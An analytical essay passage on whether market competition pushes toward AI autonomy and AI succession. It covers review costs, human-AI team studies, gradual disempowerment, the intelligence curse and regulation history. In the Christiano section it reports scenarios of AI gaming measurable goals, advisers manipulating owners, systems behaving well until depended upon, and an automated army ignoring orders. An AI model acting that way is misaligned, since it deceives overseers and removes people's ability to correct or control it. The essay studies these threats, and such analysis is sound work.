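Drago defends tools on commercial grounds. He expects workers who face automation to pay for anything that keeps them competitive. They outnumber the firms buying automation, so toolmakers could get feedback sooner and improve their products faster. This could bring costs down, as growing production did for solar panels. His own company wants to train models on one person's data so that the models can use that person's taste and unwritten know-how. He also favours powerful narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

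Drago admits that such tools may not stay cost-competitive on every task, and that his market would shrink if automation took away his customers' incomes. Part of his case is also out of date. In late 2025 he could cite forecasts that called 2025, at best, the year of "stumbling agents", but a year later agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Tacit knowledge also protects workers less than it seems to, because once a model has learned what a worker knows, an employer could run the model without the worker, unless the worker controls it.

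### When a human reviewer pays

A firm does not have to choose between a pure tool and an unsupervised agent. It can let AI make each decision and pay a person to review it. Review pays when the fall in expected loss exceeds its cost:

(error rate without review − error rate with review) × loss per error > cost of review.

Suppose that review costs $60 per decision:

| Situation | Errors without review | Errors with review | Loss per error | Saving from review | Does it pay? |
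|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI | 2% | 0.5% | $10,000 | $150 | Yes |
| Better AI | 0.6% | 0.5% | $10,000 | $10 | No |
| Better AI, tenfold liability | 0.6% | 0.5% | $100,000 | $100 | Yes |

The firm drops the reviewer once the AI's error rate falls below 1.1%, without anyone deciding that people should matter less. If courts then raise the firm's liability for each error at least sixfold, the firm brings the reviewer back on the same calculation.

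The firm counts only the losses it bears itself. If customers absorb nine-tenths of each $10,000 loss, reviewing the early AI saves the firm only $15, and it would never hire a reviewer. The cost of review also includes delay, which may be trivial for a mortgage but ruinous for a trading firm.

The table assumes that a reviewer leaves 0.5% of decisions wrong however good the AI becomes. A reviewer might instead keep catching three-quarters of the errors, as with the early AI. Reviewing the better AI's decisions would then cut errors from 0.6% to 0.15% and save $45 per case, which is still less than the review costs. But if the AI can identify a tenth of its cases that contain 80% of its errors, reviewing only those would save $360 per case reviewed, more than the review costs. The firm would then keep those reviews and drop the other nine-tenths.

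Reviewers may also lose skill without practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics point out that the patients before and after differed, so the evidence of lost skill is weak. If the effect is real, a firm that drops its reviewers may find them less useful when it wants them back.

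### People, AI and the two together

Experiments can test whether a person still adds anything to a good AI system. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI outperformed people alone, but on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Margondai and colleagues report that this result depended on which was stronger. The combination beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, and fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI when the AI was better.

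Most of those experiments used older and simpler AI. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered only generative AI and used AI agents to do the searching and calculation. It drew 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, so a typical person with AI would outscore about 70% of those without it. But in the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

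Combinations of people and AI did better when each took different parts of a task, though the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The researchers also checked only small samples of the AI agents' work by hand and included only peer-reviewed papers, which rarely cover the newest models.

Medicine has some of the most careful trials. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024 in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

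Newer AI systems help doctors more than earlier ones did. The 2026 simulation study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found that an AI assistant raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. But AI working alone has also improved. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another randomised trial from the same year in which physicians with AI did better than those with conventional resources, but not clearly better than AI alone.

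Two studies suggest why combining human and AI judgement falls short. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but only 35% of the time if one did. These two percentages are based on only 48 decisions.

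The assistant ran on Llama-4 Scout, which newer models outperform. GPT-5 alone answered about 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly. A hospital might therefore have got better answers from GPT-5 alone than from doctors using Llama-4 Scout.

The second study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), is more encouraging about what people could contribute. It later added a randomised study of 101 American general physicians, who wrote treatment plans based on real requests for specialist advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they still scored below leading models working alone, largely because they left out good suggestions. If they had added all the AI's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI, because they knew things it missed.

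A person and an AI working together can outperform either one alone, but they need to know whose answer to trust. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) used image-labelling tests to measure how well each partner's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Teaming up gained 2.1% where the person and AI were similar in this respect, and 5.8% where they differed most. A firm would keep a person for gains of that size if errors were expensive, but probably not otherwise.

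AI can also take over the reviewing. Wu and colleagues found that models from different companies could improve one another's plans, provided a strong model made the final check. Suppose the firm in the example could use a second AI to cut the error rate from 0.6% to 0.5% for $1 per decision. Tenfold liability would then give the firm a reason to pay for the AI review, but not for a human reviewer. To be worth paying for, a human reviewer would have to catch errors that both AIs miss, or satisfy a court, insurer or customer that would not accept an AI reviewer.

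### How much firms already hand over

Programmers were among the first to face this choice in daily work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user to approve each potentially risky action. According to Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the agent's longest runs without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often, because they had moved from checking every step to watching for trouble.

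In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would review Claude Code's actions in place of the user on most plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and in October it extended this to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic says the check caught more dangerous commands in its tests than manual review did. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when people use it more, but the result is plausible because people who approve hundreds of requests a day stop reading them.

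Programmers are still involved in this work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. They give it tasks, answer its questions and judge the results. This evidence comes from one company and from programming, where people can test most work before using it, so it may not predict what hospitals or banks will do.

The move from tools to agents is clearer in customer service. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support workers at a software company that introduced an AI tool to suggest replies. The workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and beginners gained the most. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling conversations by itself and doing the work of 700 people. A year later its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began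 recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. This evidence concerns the AI of 2024, and a better system might lead Klarna to change course again.

Evidence on employment is harder to interpret. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, relative to less exposed ones. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain part of this. Margondai and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that in experiments people's work was shifting towards checking and oversight, but this was barely visible in labour-market data.

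### Work that people keep

Even if AI fully automates most tasks, many people may still have jobs. Suppose a project takes ten hours and AI can do nine of them almost instantly. One person can then complete ten times as many projects. If lower prices raise demand tenfold, employment stays the same, but if demand only triples, employment falls by 70%. The remaining hour of work is a bottleneck, and people who can do it may earn more. How long this lasts depends on why that work still needs a person.

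**Law.** Drexler points out that laws and institutional rules require human oversight of medical research, so oversight is part of the task and competitors can't skip it to save time. This requirement lasts only as long as the rules do. Oversight can also become a formality, as Gwern fears has begun to happen in drone warfare, where operational pressure may lead human overseers to approve decisions without scrutiny.

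Some customers want a person who can explain a decision and answer for it. This preference will probably weaken wherever AI earns trust through a good record, as it has among programmers. It may last longer where mistakes are rare but terrible, because a good record then takes many years to establish.

A designer's judgement of what a client will like is a prediction that AI can learn to make. But the client is the one whose own preference has to be satisfied, so taste protects the client's role better than the designer's job.

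**Physical presence.** Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Homes are cluttered and no two are alike, so cleaners' jobs may be safer from automation for now than office workers' jobs. But cleaning doesn't require a human body in the way that a law can require a human signature, so this bottleneck lasts only until robots are good and cheap enough.

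Predictions about which human strengths will last have a poor record. Margondai and colleagues include solving unfamiliar problems among these strengths, citing ARC-AGI-2, a set of novel puzzles on which leading AI systems scored under 5% in 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. The work safest from automation may be work that people value because a human does it. For example, people still pay to watch chess grandmasters play each other, although programs have been able to beat every grandmaster for about two decades.

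For most other work, Gwern and Barnett and colleagues are probably right that competition pushes towards autonomous agents. Once AI does a whole task better and more cheaply than a person with a tool, a firm that keeps the person is at a disadvantage, unless liability, law or its customers make the person worth the cost. But automating a task does not determine whom the work serves. A driverless taxi has no driver, but the passenger still chooses the destination and the company still collects the fare.

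## From doing the work to holding the power

If AI did every paid job but people still owned the firms, set the firms' aims and could replace the AI systems, AI succession would not have happened. So the market argument works only if competition rewards handing over power as well as work, or if power goes to whoever does the work even when nobody hands it over.

### A ladder of delegation

Delegation to AI can go further and further, as the example of a grocery chain shows:

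| Rung | Example | Does going this far help the chain compete? |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out tasks | AI places the orders a manager has chosen | Yes, it saves wages |
| Advising | AI recommends products, and a manager decides | Yes, if the advice is good |
| Deciding within limits | AI sets prices and buys stock within a budget | Yes, it reacts faster than a person |
| Setting goals | AI decides whether to expand, cut prices or leave the grocery trade | Sometimes |
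| Owning assets | AI holds the chain's shares and keeps the profits | Rarely |
| Holding control that nobody can revoke | No owner, court or government can replace the AI | No, but keeping control revocable costs money |

The advantage of handing work over to AI first becomes doubtful when that work is setting goals. AI may be better than any executive at finding the most profitable strategy, in which case a company gains by letting it choose. But the AI is then still pursuing the owners' goal of profit, and they gain nothing by letting it pursue a different one.

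Competition gives owners even less reason to hand over their shares. Suppose the chain earns $10 million a year under human managers and $15 million under AI. An owner who gives the AI a fifth of the shares gets $12 million instead of the full $15 million. Companies give executives shares to make them work harder, but a system that does its best without pay doesn't need that incentive. This would change if AI systems had aims of their own and worked well only for a reward.

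Lawmakers might let AI own assets for other reasons. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations run by AI systems as a way to settle who is liable for what AI agents do. It accepts that successful ones would accumulate resources, but argues that humans would still vote and regulate AI. Owning assets is therefore different from holding irrevocable control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment, which happens only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

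Competition can make it hard to take control back from AI, even though it doesn't reward companies for giving control away. Shops don't attract customers by making their AI impossible to remove. But supermarkets often earn only two or three cents on each dollar of sales, so a chain that spends one of those cents on staff who could run the stores without AI gives up a third to a half of its profit. A rival without such staff can then undercut it, unless a rule makes every chain keep a fallback.

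### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well today.
2. They do so partly because people steer them, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to keep them running.
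3. AI will make people less necessary, and competition will encourage organisations to replace them.
4. People will then find it harder to steer these systems, and the systems will have less reason to serve them.
5. A loss of influence in one system will weaken people's influence in the others.
6. Eventually people will be unable to regain their influence.

Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, most people lose that income, and firms that sell to other automated firms may outgrow those that sell to people. Competition also pushes managers to give AI more authority.

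**Culture.** Until now, people have had to create culture and pass it on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write most of the stories, news and arguments, ideas that harm people could spread more easily, including the idea that AI ought to be in charge. Tom Davidson rejects much of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) but accepts this point.

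Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives people some power over their governments. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would have less to fear from either. Politicians might also rely on AI to draft laws and explain what existing laws mean.

The argument does not require any AI system to want power. Its most important premise is that institutions serve people because the institutions need them, and history gives this some support. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war in which it had needed them as soldiers and munitions workers. But governments also pay pensions to retired people whose work they no longer need. Pensioners can vote, and younger workers expect to become pensioners. The vote can therefore protect people who do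 no work, though nobody knows how well it would protect them if hardly anyone worked.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare advanced AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has little financial reason to educate its people, because it does not need to tax their work. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on AI revenue to lose interest in people in the same way.

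They expect automation to move up the hierarchy within companies. Firms would first hire fewer beginners, then dismiss junior staff, managers and finally executives, until a board finds that its company does best with no employees. They call this last stage their most speculative. Even then, the board would have made the decision, and AI would set the company's goals while shareholders still owned its assets.

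Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 live births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that how much such rulers spend on welfare depends on the threats they see to their rule. Norway, which was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen.

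These cases suggest that good institutions can protect people from the resource curse if they exist before the revenue arrives. But AI may strain those institutions more than oil does. Oil states still need people to pump the oil and guard the palace, whereas a ruler with an automated army would have less reason to fear an uprising.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If the share from taxes on AI companies approached the share those two countries get from oil, Drago and Laine would take that as a sign that the curse had begun. They reject the view that the curse is inevitable, and want developers to build AI that makes people more productive and governments to strengthen democracy first.

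*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues by a self-described technological determinist, shares the worry, arguing that people whose work no government needs would have to rely on "the kindness of rulers" or on whatever power they had without economic leverage. It also argues that how an outcome comes about matters even if the outcome is inevitable. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada became independent peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India became independent.

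### Christiano's slow loss of control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how even owners might lose control. He started from the fact that AI is easier to train towards a goal people can measure than towards what they really want. For example, a police force might train a system to reduce reported crime, and the system might succeed by discouraging people from reporting it.

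At first people notice such failures and choose better measures. As the systems become more complex, people need AI to make these corrections too, and that AI also works towards something measurable. In Winner's reverse adaptation, people change their aims to suit their machines, whereas in Christiano's account they keep their aims but can no longer tell whether the machines are achieving them. Investors still "own" profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having the effect they want. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and thought there might be no moment when everyone agreed something had gone wrong.

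Some systems might also seek influence for themselves and behave well until people depend on them. A general might then give an order and find that the automated army ignores it. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because the AI systems doing almost everything in the world would not want them to.

This describes what happens if researchers fail to make AI that tries to do what people intend. It does not show that competition would take power from owners whose AI does try to do so.

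### Shareholders and their managers

Shareholders have delegated nearly all decisions to managers for more than a century without losing their companies. Few of Apple's shareholders could design a phone, but they receive dividends and can elect a new board. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) relates AI to the principal–agent problem, in which a person delegates a task to someone with different motives. Companies already limit this problem with audits, bonuses and lawsuits.

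Davidson argues that owners could compete just as well by letting AI run everything and collecting the profits. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them. He also expects that obedient and truthful AI would warn its owners if they were about to lose power, and that the owners would have every reason to listen.

Even AI systems that owned assets might take a long time to overtake people in wealth. Suppose they start with 1% of all wealth, everyone earns 10% a year on investments, and people spend 3% of their wealth each year while AI systems spend nothing. AI systems would need about 166 years to own half. That would fall to about 64 years if AI systems earned 15% while people still earned 10%, but people could hire the same AI to invest for them. This calculation assumes that governments protect people's property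 and that the AI systems advising people are honest.

The main reply is that oversight means little if nobody can follow the decisions. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. An AI system that officially only advises can gain real authority by choosing which options a manager sees, even if the manager still signs every decision.

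In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects very few humans to understand the most important fields. Even a supervisor who understood the field would have less than three seconds for each decision if they had to approve 10,000 in an eight-hour day. They could use another AI to check the decisions, but would then have to know whether to trust that AI.

Human managers are also easier to replace. A rival executive can read the accounts and tell the board what is wrong. If one developer's model ran most companies, a board that dismissed it might only be able to hire another copy.

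Replying to Davidson, Kulveit compares future owners to the British monarch. The country's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say over the taxes it collects. Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this. This is a good objection, because it makes the British case more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. Still, the monarchy shows that someone can keep a title long after losing its power.

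Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI would obey. If it serves the state as a whole, officials may end up approving whatever it decides. If it serves the president personally, the country could become a dictatorship. A third possibility is to give the legislature, the courts and the president separate AI systems that each obey the law, much as human officials are supposed to. This would preserve the division of power, provided each branch could check that its system really worked for it.

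### When a few people hold the power

Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on AI that doesn't do what people want or end with a few people in charge. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of these, though he calls his notes very rough.

Rule by a few people is not AI succession, because humans still hold the power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, an anonymous expert worried that people would delegate key decisions to tools from the top two AI companies, which would give those companies' owners more influence.

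For most people, it might make little difference whether AI or a few shareholders hold power. It matters for the inevitability argument, though, because AI could take over all work and most people could lose their influence without AI succession following. The same evidence often fits both outcomes. If millions of people lose their jobs and political influence, for example, that doesn't show whether AI or a few shareholders are gaining power.

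Concentrated power could make AI succession less likely, because a few dozen leaders can agree on limits more easily than thousands can. It could also make succession more likely, since AI would have to deceive or outmanoeuvre far fewer people. An owner might also leave everything to an AI system when they die.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but, in Jedlička's view, omit feedback that would slow it. People might form movements against AI or reject systems that others impose on them, and countries might adopt AI at different speeds. The expectation of very powerful AI might itself cause a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before the technology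 arrives.

This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast. People have already resisted with some success, as when Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. But the studios gave way because they needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, strikes will become less effective as AI improves, and people have more power to set limits now than they will later. Jedlička shows that the process could stop or change direction, but does not show that its opponents would win.

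### Early evidence

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to rate whether a conversation could lead someone to:

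- form false beliefs about reality;
- leave moral judgements to the AI;
- let the AI make decisions or take actions that depend on the person's own values.

The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and seemed to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

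These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of severe cases among them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of people who gave ratings may have changed. Users rated the moderate and severe cases more positively than average. This somewhat supports the market argument, because a company that trains AI to please its users may teach it to take over their judgement.

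The study measured potential harm more than actual harm, and it covered individuals' chats rather than control of companies or governments. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than what they measured. A person who lets Claude write a love letter can stop tomorrow, so the study contains little evidence about control that people cannot take back.

Workers' share of national income is a broader measure. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described the American share as steady at around 60%. Employees' pay and benefits alone come to roughly half of gross domestic income, a share that has fallen since its peak around 1970. The 60% figure is higher partly because it also includes what self-employed people earn from their work.

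If AI were replacing workers, one would expect labour's share of income to fall, and a lower share would weaken the influence people get from being needed. But most of the fall since 1970 came before companies used generative AI, and profits from the AI boom can lower the share without any worker losing a job.

A falling labour share does not show that AI is gaining power. Income that does not go to workers goes mostly to the owners of capital, who are people. The labour share could fall to zero while human shareholders owned everything and could still dismiss the AI that ran their companies. The figures would look the same if those shareholders had lost all real control, because national accounts record who receives income but not who decides how it is used.

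## How rules change what competition rewards

If the law makes every grocery chain keep staff who could run its stores without AI, all the chains bear the cost, and none can undercut the others by dropping the precaution.

Markets reward profit, and laws, taxes and liability rules regularly change what is profitable. The market argument for AI succession therefore depends on the premise that no such rule will change what competition rewards in AI. This could be true if firms and countries that refuse such rules outgrow those that accept them.

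### What a legislature can change

Governments have at least five ways to make human control pay:

- **Liability:** a firm that has to pay for the harm its AI does to others has more reason to employ human reviewers.
- **Licensing:** a regulator can close a firm that breaks the rules, which costs the firm more than most fines.
- **Required sign-off:** no firm can save money by leaving out a person's approval.
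- **Limits on ownership:** if AI systems cannot own shares or property, profits and votes stay with people. A Utah law of 2024 forbids public bodies to grant AI legal personhood. But an AI system could still run a company that people own, so this protects their title more than their control.
- **Taxes:** these change the price of people relative to machines.

Existing taxes often favour machines over workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25.5–33.5% but software and equipment at about 5%. Suppose tax takes 30% of what a firm pays for a worker and 5% of what it pays for a machine. A worker who wants $70 after tax costs the firm $100, while a machine that would cost $80 without tax costs about $84 for the same work. The firm buys the machine, although without taxes it would have hired the worker. Firms'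 apparent preference for AI may therefore come partly from tax law.

A rule changes behaviour only if breaking it costs more than it saves. Under the European Union's AI Act, a large company that neglects human oversight of a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €1 billion in revenue, the maximum is €30 million. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the expected fine is at most €3 million, which would not deter a company that saves €5 million by dismissing its overseers.

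### Three regulated industries

Britain's early limits on child labour in cotton mills failed for lack of enforcement. Peel's Act of 1802 banned night work for apprentices and limited their day to 12 hours, but the visitors who inspected the mills often knew the owners, according to the UK Parliament's website. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week. It also provided for four inspectors, who could enter any mill by day or night (text of the Act, The Victorian Web).

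Mill owners had good reason to cheat, because child labour was cheap. They had to provide two hours of schooling a day for children under thirteen, and *Factory Acts* cites the economic historian Clark Nardinelli's view that this cost and the limit on children's hours acted together as an implicit tax on child labour. Four inspectors could not watch some 4,000 mills closely, and Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors* describes their difficulty in checking children's ages, even though doctors had to certify them. Still, the recorded share of cotton workers under thirteen fell from about 13% in 1835 to about 5% in 1838.

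The law was only one cause of the decline in child labour. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi, 1994) found that children's share of the cotton mill workforce had already fallen significantly before the 1830s, partly because the industry had trained a supply of experienced adults. Some owners may also have wanted the rules. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (Jane Takes On History, 2020) summarises the economist Howard Marvel's argument that big mills joined humanitarians in supporting regulation, though its author is not sure he proves it. If he is right, some firms may support a rule because they expect it to hurt their rivals more, so a rule does not always have to overcome opposition from the whole industry.

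The British cotton industry grew after Parliament cut the working day of women and teenagers to ten hours in 1847. Its mills used nearly twice as much raw cotton in 1860 as in 1850. The economist Nassau Senior had claimed in 1837 that mills earned their entire net profit in the last hour of the day, so cutting an hour would eliminate it. British mills could absorb the cost of the rule because they had better machinery and more experienced workers than most foreign rivals. An industry with a smaller lead might not have done so well.

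In 1978 the United States began to let airlines set their own fares and routes but kept its safety rules. Airlines have since competed fiercely on price, and several large ones have gone bankrupt, yet flying has become much safer. Safety rules also require large airliners to carry two pilots, even though the autopilot does most of the flying. The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that pilotless planes could save the industry about $35 billion a year, but no airline can get any of those savings while regulators would ground its pilotless planes. In 2025, the European aviation regulator concluded that nobody could yet show that leaving one pilot in charge during the cruise was as safe as having two.

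Enforcement has sometimes been too weak. Boeing wanted to sell its 737 MAX as a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if its pilots needed that training. American regulators had delegated much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand the plane's new flight-control software. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators grounded the model for about 20 months, and the affair cost Boeing more than $20 billion. This was far more than Boeing could have hoped to gain, but the losses came only after the deaths. A penalty after the event would be useless for an AI system that nobody could shut down.

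In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work, not just that they are safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year to about 16, though the decline had begun before the law. In the 1970s, many drugs reached British patients years before American ones. Despite this burden, companies did not give up on American customers. Wherever a company was based, it needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell to them. In 2023, 64% of the new drugs that the FDA approved had not yet been approved anywhere else.

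### When firms and countries can leave

The main objection to relying on law is that each legislature governs only its own territory. Firms and capital can move to countries with looser rules, and a country that lets AI make more decisions may grow faster than the rest.

Competition between governments can weaken the rules they set. In 1913 New Jersey, then the most popular legal home for large American companies, tightened its antitrust laws. Companies reincorporated in Delaware, and most did not return even after New Jersey loosened its laws again a few years later. Average corporate tax rates around the world fell from about 40% in 1980 to under 25% by the early 2020s, as countries competed for investment.

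The history of child labour is less encouraging in America than in Britain. In the early twentieth century, southern states had weaker limits than New England, and by the mid-1920s the South had overtaken New England in cotton spinning. Low adult wages probably contributed more to this shift than child labour did, but northern mill owners could point to southern competition when they opposed stricter laws. In 1916 Congress passed a law to stop interstate trade in goods made by children, but the Supreme Court struck it down two years later. Lasting federal limits came only in 1938.

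Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect" after California's limits on car exhaust, which other states copied and carmakers learned to meet. The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes a similar "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European rules worldwide because that is easier than making a separate product for Europe. She expects this where a large market has strict rules and capable regulators, customers cannot easily move, and separate versions are expensive.

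How easily a company can escape a rule by moving depends largely on whether the rule covers companies based in a place or anyone who sells there. A company that incorporated in Delaware could still sell in New Jersey, so it lost little by leaving New Jersey. A drug company that moves abroad still needs the FDA's approval to sell to Americans. The United States also bars airlines from adding American routes if their home country has poor safety oversight, so a lax government can harm its own airlines.

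AI meets some of Bradford's conditions. A German hospital cannot move its patients to a country that lets AI treat them without a doctor, so Germany can require that a doctor be involved. But software is easy to adapt, so a developer could add a human approval step only for European customers. European rules may therefore protect human decisions in Europe without spreading very far.

The effect on growth is a more serious problem, because a country cannot avoid it by controlling access to its market. Suppose two countries could each grow by 5% a year, but one requires human control over important decisions. If this slows its growth by 0.1 percentage points, the other country's economy will be only 5% larger after fifty years. If it slows growth by three percentage points, the other country's economy will be more than four times as large. Legislatures can limit the loss of growth by choosing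 which forms of human control to require. Requiring a person to approve every loan would give up much of the benefit of AI, but requiring human shareholders who can dismiss the AI would probably slow growth much less, since competition gives owners little reason to hand over their shares.

### Legal duties to keep people in charge

Europe has gone furthest in requiring human oversight of AI. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that this right can apply to an automated credit score if a lender relies heavily on it, so a bank cannot avoid the law just by having an employee pass on the result.

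The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants. Its *Article 14* requires developers to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. When a system identifies somebody remotely by their face or other physical features, two competent people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can exempt police and border officials.

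However, these duties are not yet in force. In May 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

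Competition also played a part, as the market argument would predict. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that supporters spoke of reducing burdens and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". But Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains that the changes were more cosmetic than real. The EU kept the oversight duties and added new bans, including one on AI that makes intimate deepfakes without consent. So far, competitive pressure has helped delay the rules but has not removed them.

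Even when the duties apply, they may achieve little. Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, not that a person make each decision, so an overseer could meet the letter of the law and still approve nearly everything. A forum essay, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, objects that there is no evidence such oversight works, but this is too sweeping, since reviewers do catch some errors.

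There is better evidence that governments can take decisions back from machines. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Officials stopped 31 of them after putting them into use. Eighteen were bans or moratoria that came before any confirmed use, many of them on facial recognition. The most common reasons, which often overlapped, were:

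| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Official doubts that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called Midas to accuse people of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations that Midas had made without human involvement and found 93% of them wrong. The agency stopped using Midas for automated fraud decisions after about two years, but other agencies could take much longer to drop a system. Los Angeles police used the crime-prediction program PredPol from 2009 to 2020.

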